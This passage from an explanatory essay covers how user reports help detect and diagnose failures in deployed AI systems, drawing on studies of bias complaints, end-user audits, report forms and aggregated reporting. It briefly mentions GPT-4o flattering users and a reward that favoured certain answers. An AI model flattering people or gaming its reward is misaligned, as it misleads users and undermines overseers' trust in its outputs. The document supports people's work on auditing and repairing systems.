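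| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested a cause or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Gave evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spread information | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Added social or technical background | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacted emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

The program was only 88% accurate, so the smallest percentages are rough. Even so, users noticed and publicised failures far more than they tried to explain them. About 660 tweets suggested a cause or a test, going by these percentages, and all but about 20 of those were about Twitter's cropping. In each case, between 86% and 94% of participants posted only once.

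A single post can help a debugger if it includes the input and the result. Li and colleagues believe the emotional and informative tweets helped in another way, by prompting companies and authorities to respond. Without that pressure, a problem can go unfixed, as happened with Portrait AI, which got little press. Users noticed that the app turned people of colour into white people, and its developer acknowledged that the training data was mostly portraits of Europeans. The developer promised a fix "soon" in the app's description, but the problem was still there when the study was written up.

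### Who recognises a failure

Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed image search results to 2,179 people in the United States to find out whose judgement to seek (*Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*). Each person saw one neutral set, such as pictures of trees, and three sets that earlier researchers had called biased, such as results for "doctor" that showed only white men. Participants rated how harmful each set was on a seven-point scale.

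When searches showed only men, 69% of people of marginalised genders, such as women, called the results harmful, compared with 45% of other people. After allowing for other factors, their odds of giving a higher harm rating were 1.89 times as high. When searches showed only heterosexual couples, the odds were 1.84 times as high among people who were not heterosexual. Belonging to a marginalised race did not have a similar effect, and the researchers don't know why. People who often experienced discrimination gave higher harm ratings, as did those with friends or relatives of marginalised genders or sexual orientations. Familiarity with algorithms made no detectable difference.

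A company that asks only its engineers may therefore underestimate how serious some failures are. But the participants judged preselected results, so the study does not show who would have noticed the problem unprompted.

### Helping to locate the fault

Outsiders can sometimes reveal a fault in data they have never seen. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. One practitioner's team had built a model to predict who would donate to a client institution. After talking to past donors from minority backgrounds, the team realised that its training data favoured privileged groups and left such donors out, and it changed how it built the models. The donors did not need to understand the model to contribute what they knew about who gives money.

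A readable explanation could let more people help with a diagnosis, because they could check it using what they know about the subject, without understanding the network. If an explanation showed that a model treated asthma as lowering a pneumonia patient's risk, any doctor could say whether that made sense, even one who couldn't spot a bad weight in a neural network. An engineer could then look for the reason in the data.

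Some evidence suggests that people can help diagnose a model without knowing its internals. The crowd workers who marked irrelevant words in newsgroup posts helped to improve one this way. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining a popular model that detects toxic comments. After each person labelled a few comments, the tool predicted how that person would label the rest and highlighted topics on which the model disagreed with those predictions. The participants found problems that experts had already reported, as well as less familiar ones. For example, the model missed veiled hate and flagged slurs that the communities they target have reclaimed.

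This tool shows where a model fails, but an engineer still has to find out why. Researchers could test whether explanations help subject experts find the cause by planting one and comparing how often the experts name it with and without explanations. The result is hard to predict, since even data scientists with explanation charts missed most of the planted problems in the study by Kaur and colleagues.

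### Three reports among a hundred

Few users who get a bad answer report it. Suppose a fault randomly spoils 0.8% of a chatbot's answers, and 1,000 users each make 50 requests a day. The chatbot then gives about 400 bad answers a day, and each user has a 1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33% chance of getting at least one. If 1% of the roughly 330 affected users report the problem, there will be about three reports a day.

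The company also receives about 100 ordinary complaints a day. If people complain independently of one another, the daily total typically varies by about √100 = 10, so nobody would notice a rise to 103. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the company would need more than ten weeks of daily totals to detect the increase.

The same three reports are decisive if they all name a symptom that nobody has reported before, such as Thai characters in English answers. If chance alone produced one such complaint every 100 days on average, the probability of three or more in one day would be about one in six million. Even a company that tracked 1,000 such symptoms would see a coincidence like this only about once in 16 years. This may help explain why Anthropic found the bug behind the Thai characters in eight days but took 30 to correct its routing error, which had no such distinctive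 symptom.

The number of reports also depends on how the bad answers are distributed among users. If each day's 400 bad answers all went to eight users, and 1% of affected users reported them, there would be one report about every 12 days. But people who get 50 bad answers in a row are probably more likely to complain.

### What a useful report contains

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website where people test an image generator and report harmful results. The site can show the results of two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to the much higher-quality pictures for "Indian people". In the main study, 45 students wrote 164 reports, and 74% of the reports compared prompts, so they already contained a simple counterfactual edit.

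On the form, users describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. The suggested fix helps engineers understand the complaint, even if they don't adopt it. Ten practitioners who reviewed the results found the reports useful, especially the explanations of who might be harmed. This is only their opinion, because they didn't use the reports to repair a system.

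A form for debugging also has to help engineers reproduce the failure. It could ask for:

- the exact input and answer, or a shorter input that still fails
- what the user expected, and why the answer is wrong
- the product, model version, settings and time, which software can fill in
- the number of attempts and the number of failures
- the most similar input that gave a good answer
- who could be harmed, and what the user knows about that group or subject
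- whether staff may read the conversation and contact the user

AI can help people find failures and write reports, but people who use it may stop thinking for themselves. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave 71 students 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 minutes without it to make a shopping assistant fail. The average success rate was 14.2% with assistance and 4.0% without it, though 35 students never succeeded. The AI flagged failures in 275 of 310 attempts, of which the researchers counted only 51 as successful. Students usually chose the same failure category as the AI, and they submitted 150 of its 160 draft reports unchanged.

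A reporting tool should therefore ask for the user's own observation before it offers a draft, and keep the two separate. Practitioners who reviewed the students' work also wanted the full sequence of messages so they could rerun it after a fix.

### From reports to a diagnosis

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose collecting reports about one system over time and deciding what pattern would lead to action. They draw partly on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which officials investigate whether the vaccine caused a side effect if people report it more often than expected. A hospital could do the same with software that writes up medical appointments. If clinicians' reports showed that it often made mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and tell the developer.

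A formal reporting system can also catch failures that would never spread on social media because they affect few people or are uninteresting to post about. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread quickly because it affected many kinds of users and was easy to joke about.

Staff can group reports by symptom, compare each group with its usual rate, check when and where the symptom first appeared, and then look for a recent change to the same product or model. At a company that changes something every day, some change will always come just before the first report, so timing alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the symptom appears only where the change took effect. Reports can also show that a deliberate change was a mistake, as when users' complaints led Anthropic to restore Claude Code's higher reasoning effort.

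Asking other people to confirm a report can remove mistakes, but a majority vote may also reject a correct warning. For *WeAudit*, 84 crowd workers checked the students' reports. On average, about 80% of those who checked a report understood why its writer found the result harmful. For a few reports, most of the workers did not, although everyone on the research team did. Deng and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the crowd workers.

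Suppose only one person in ten has the background to recognise a certain failure. If five randomly chosen people vote on it, the chance that at least three recognise it is less than 1%. Instead of relying on a majority, it is safer to investigate any report that staff can reproduce, and to ask someone who knows the language, group or subject whether the answer is wrong. The same rule would protect warnings from experienced testers, such as the unease some felt about GPT-4o, which counted for less than its A/B results. Votes can still help staff decide what to repair first.

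### Access that respects privacy

Engineers often need the exact conversation to reproduce a failure, but users may not want staff to read it. A product can show users what it is about to send and let them delete private details. It can then run the edited conversation several times to check that the failure still occurs. If the failure disappears, the deleted details may be part of the cause, and the user can decide whether to share them.

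Even with a fixed model version and known settings, outside researchers usually need more access to locate a fault. In 2021, Twitter published its cropping code and held a competition to look for bias in it. Companies are less likely to publish rewards or private conversations, but they could run a researcher's search themselves and return only totals. OpenAI, for example, could report how often each reward favoured answers with goblins without releasing the answers. It would have to withhold totals for very small groups because those totals might identify someone. Deng and colleagues also call for legal protection for users and outside experts who test companies' systems.

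### Unpaid work, noise and exposure

Companies benefit from reports that users write without pay. Students in the *WeAudit* study tried about five sets of prompts for each report they submitted, so a fee per report would not cover all their work. One practitioner pointed out that paying by the hour could reward people who only pretend to search. The work may also fall mainly on people from groups that a system harms, who may have to look at upsetting material about themselves.

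A company can reduce this burden by asking ordinary users for only a short note and paying anyone it asks to search for failures. Ratings that Kingsley and colleagues collected suggest that friends and relatives of people in affected groups could share some of the work. Users who write a short note are still unpaid, but they may benefit from the repair, and the company can at least tell them what came of the report.

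Grouping user reports helps even if most reports are mistaken or express a dislike rather than describe a failure, because staff can try to reproduce a few cases from each group instead of every report. But some complaints take a long time to settle. After users accused the Apple Card of bias against women, New York's financial regulator took about a year and a half to conclude that there had been no illegal discrimination. The users could compare credit limits but not see how the bank had calculated them.

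Companies also worry about exposing their flaws. One practitioner told Deng and colleagues in the 2023 interviews that users had looked for a model's worst behaviour and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Managers feared that competitors would learn about the model's weaknesses. But users can publish failures whether or not a company invites reports, as Twitter's users did. A private channel with prompt replies and an agreed publication date gives the company time to fix the failure before it becomes public.

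Private channels also make it easier to ignore people with little influence. Another practitioner said the company would have to put concerns from a major research institute ahead of those from a single user at a community college. If companies published how many reports they received about each symptom and how they responded, outsiders could see which warnings had gone unanswered.
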